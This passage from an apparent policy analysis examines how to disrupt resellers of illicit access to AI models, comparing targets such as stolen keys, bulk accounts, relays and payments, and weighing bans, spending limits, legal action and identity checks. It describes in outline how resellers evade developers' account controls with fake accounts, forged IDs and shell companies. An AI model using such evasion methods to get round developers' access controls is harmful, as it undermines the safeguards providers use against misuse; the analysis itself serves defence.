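| Relays | Many shopfronts, perhaps with fewer wholesalers | Hours or days | Developers, hosting companies, courts | Students, programmers and companies that use them |
| Payments | Highly for payment apps and cards, hardly at all for cryptocurrency | Days or weeks for a bank account, minutes for a Bitcoin address | Payment companies and their regulators | Honest sellers mistaken for resellers |
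| Escrow | Highly; a few forums matter most | Days for the forum, much longer for trust | Police | Few outsiders |
| Hijacked computing power | Very little; each server has a different owner | Hours | Server owners, hosting companies | Almost nobody |
| Access brokers | Many sellers on a few forums | Days, or less if they already sell privately | Police, and companies that secure their networks | Few outsiders |

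The most concentrated target is not always the best one. Escrow depends on a few people, but most AI resellers don't need it. Payment apps are concentrated too, but the companies that most want to stop resellers have little control over them.

Stolen credentials are too scattered for a raid to remove, but their owners can make each one less valuable. Suppose a reseller uses one company's key to run up $100,000 in charges. If every company set a $500 spending limit, the reseller would need 200 keys to provide the same service. The limit would also cap each company's losses whether or not police caught the thief. Securing an exposed server likewise protects its owner without an arrest, and it harms hardly any bystanders.

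Bulk accounts look like the most promising target for developers, given an encouraging precedent at Twitter. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, worked out what the sellers' accounts had in common, and helped Twitter find millions of others. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later this had fallen to 50%.

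Sellers of Twitter accounts didn't change their prices, so a working account at first cost ten times as much as before, and two weeks later twice as much. If an AI developer also disabled 90% of the logins on sale, a relay that paid $20 per login would have to spend $20,000 to replace 100 working accounts, instead of $2,000. But the Twitter sellers adapted within two weeks, so the developer would have to keep buying accounts and updating its methods.

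A developer could also buy service from a relay and see which accounts its test requests come from. If a relay with 100 accounts chose one at random for each request, it would take about 226 requests on average to reveal 90 of them. The tests would reveal far fewer if the relay kept each customer on one account, and its operator might learn to recognise test buyers, as counterfeiters' payment processors did.

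Once a developer has found the accounts, it would probably do better to close them all together than a few each day. A relay can pass on the cost of a few bans a day to its customers, but losing most of its accounts in one afternoon would bring complaints from all its customers at once. The booter studies support this, since the FBI's seizure of many sites in 2018 had a much longer effect than the loss of Webstresser alone.

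The developer would also cut off the relay's ordinary customers, some of whom have no official way to buy the model where they live. A criminal who switches to an open-weight model may get a worse tool, but the developer can no longer see what the criminal does next.

### Going after the resellers

Feldman and two co-authors argue in *Lawfare* that the US government already has the tools to pursue the companies and individuals who resell American models in China. These resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, take payment through WeChat or Alipay, and send customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

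American authorities would find Taobao, WeChat and Alipay harder to reach because they are Chinese, and China mostly leaves small relays alone. GitHub is American and easier to reach, but ARTEX kept spreading after GitHub removed it. The accounts are a better target, because resellers have to open them with American developers and often outside China. Acting against account suppliers would also affect a business that supports spam and bank fraud.

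Legal action might deter companies with offices and staff, such as the resellers in the Beijing office building, more than anonymous Telegram sellers because the companies have more to lose. But this is true only if a foreign sanction or court order can affect their money, suppliers or travel. If the larger resellers closed, past booter takedowns suggest that smaller ones would take over many of their customers within weeks.

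The main objection to tighter controls is that they create business for people who know how to evade them, as Anthropic's identity checks did. Sellers of fraudulent software certificates, which make a program look trustworthy, have also evaded identity checks. The legal blog internetcases describes a May 2026 ruling in a case between Microsoft and sellers who had used shell companies and forged government IDs to get certificates. Microsoft had cancelled more than 200 of the certificates in October 2025, but the sellers continued, and Microsoft had to ask a court to let it seize their domain.

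The objection is right about the new business, but the checks can still work. In an invented example, suppliers sell relays 1,000 accounts a week at $5 each. An identity check then adds $30 to the price of each account, and sales fall to 300. Relays get 70% fewer new accounts but spend $10,500 a week on them instead of $5,000, and $9,000 of that goes to people who provide documents and faces. The check has made resold access scarcer, but it has also created a trade in identities that can be used for other frauds.

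Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many accounts the check removes and what else the identities could be used for. If sales fell only to 900, the market for evasion would take in $27,000 a week and the shortage would hardly affect relays. Developers could limit this side effect by requiring identity documents only where an account can do unusual damage, so that suppliers couldn't resell identities for the other accounts, and detecting resellers among those accounts by their behavior.
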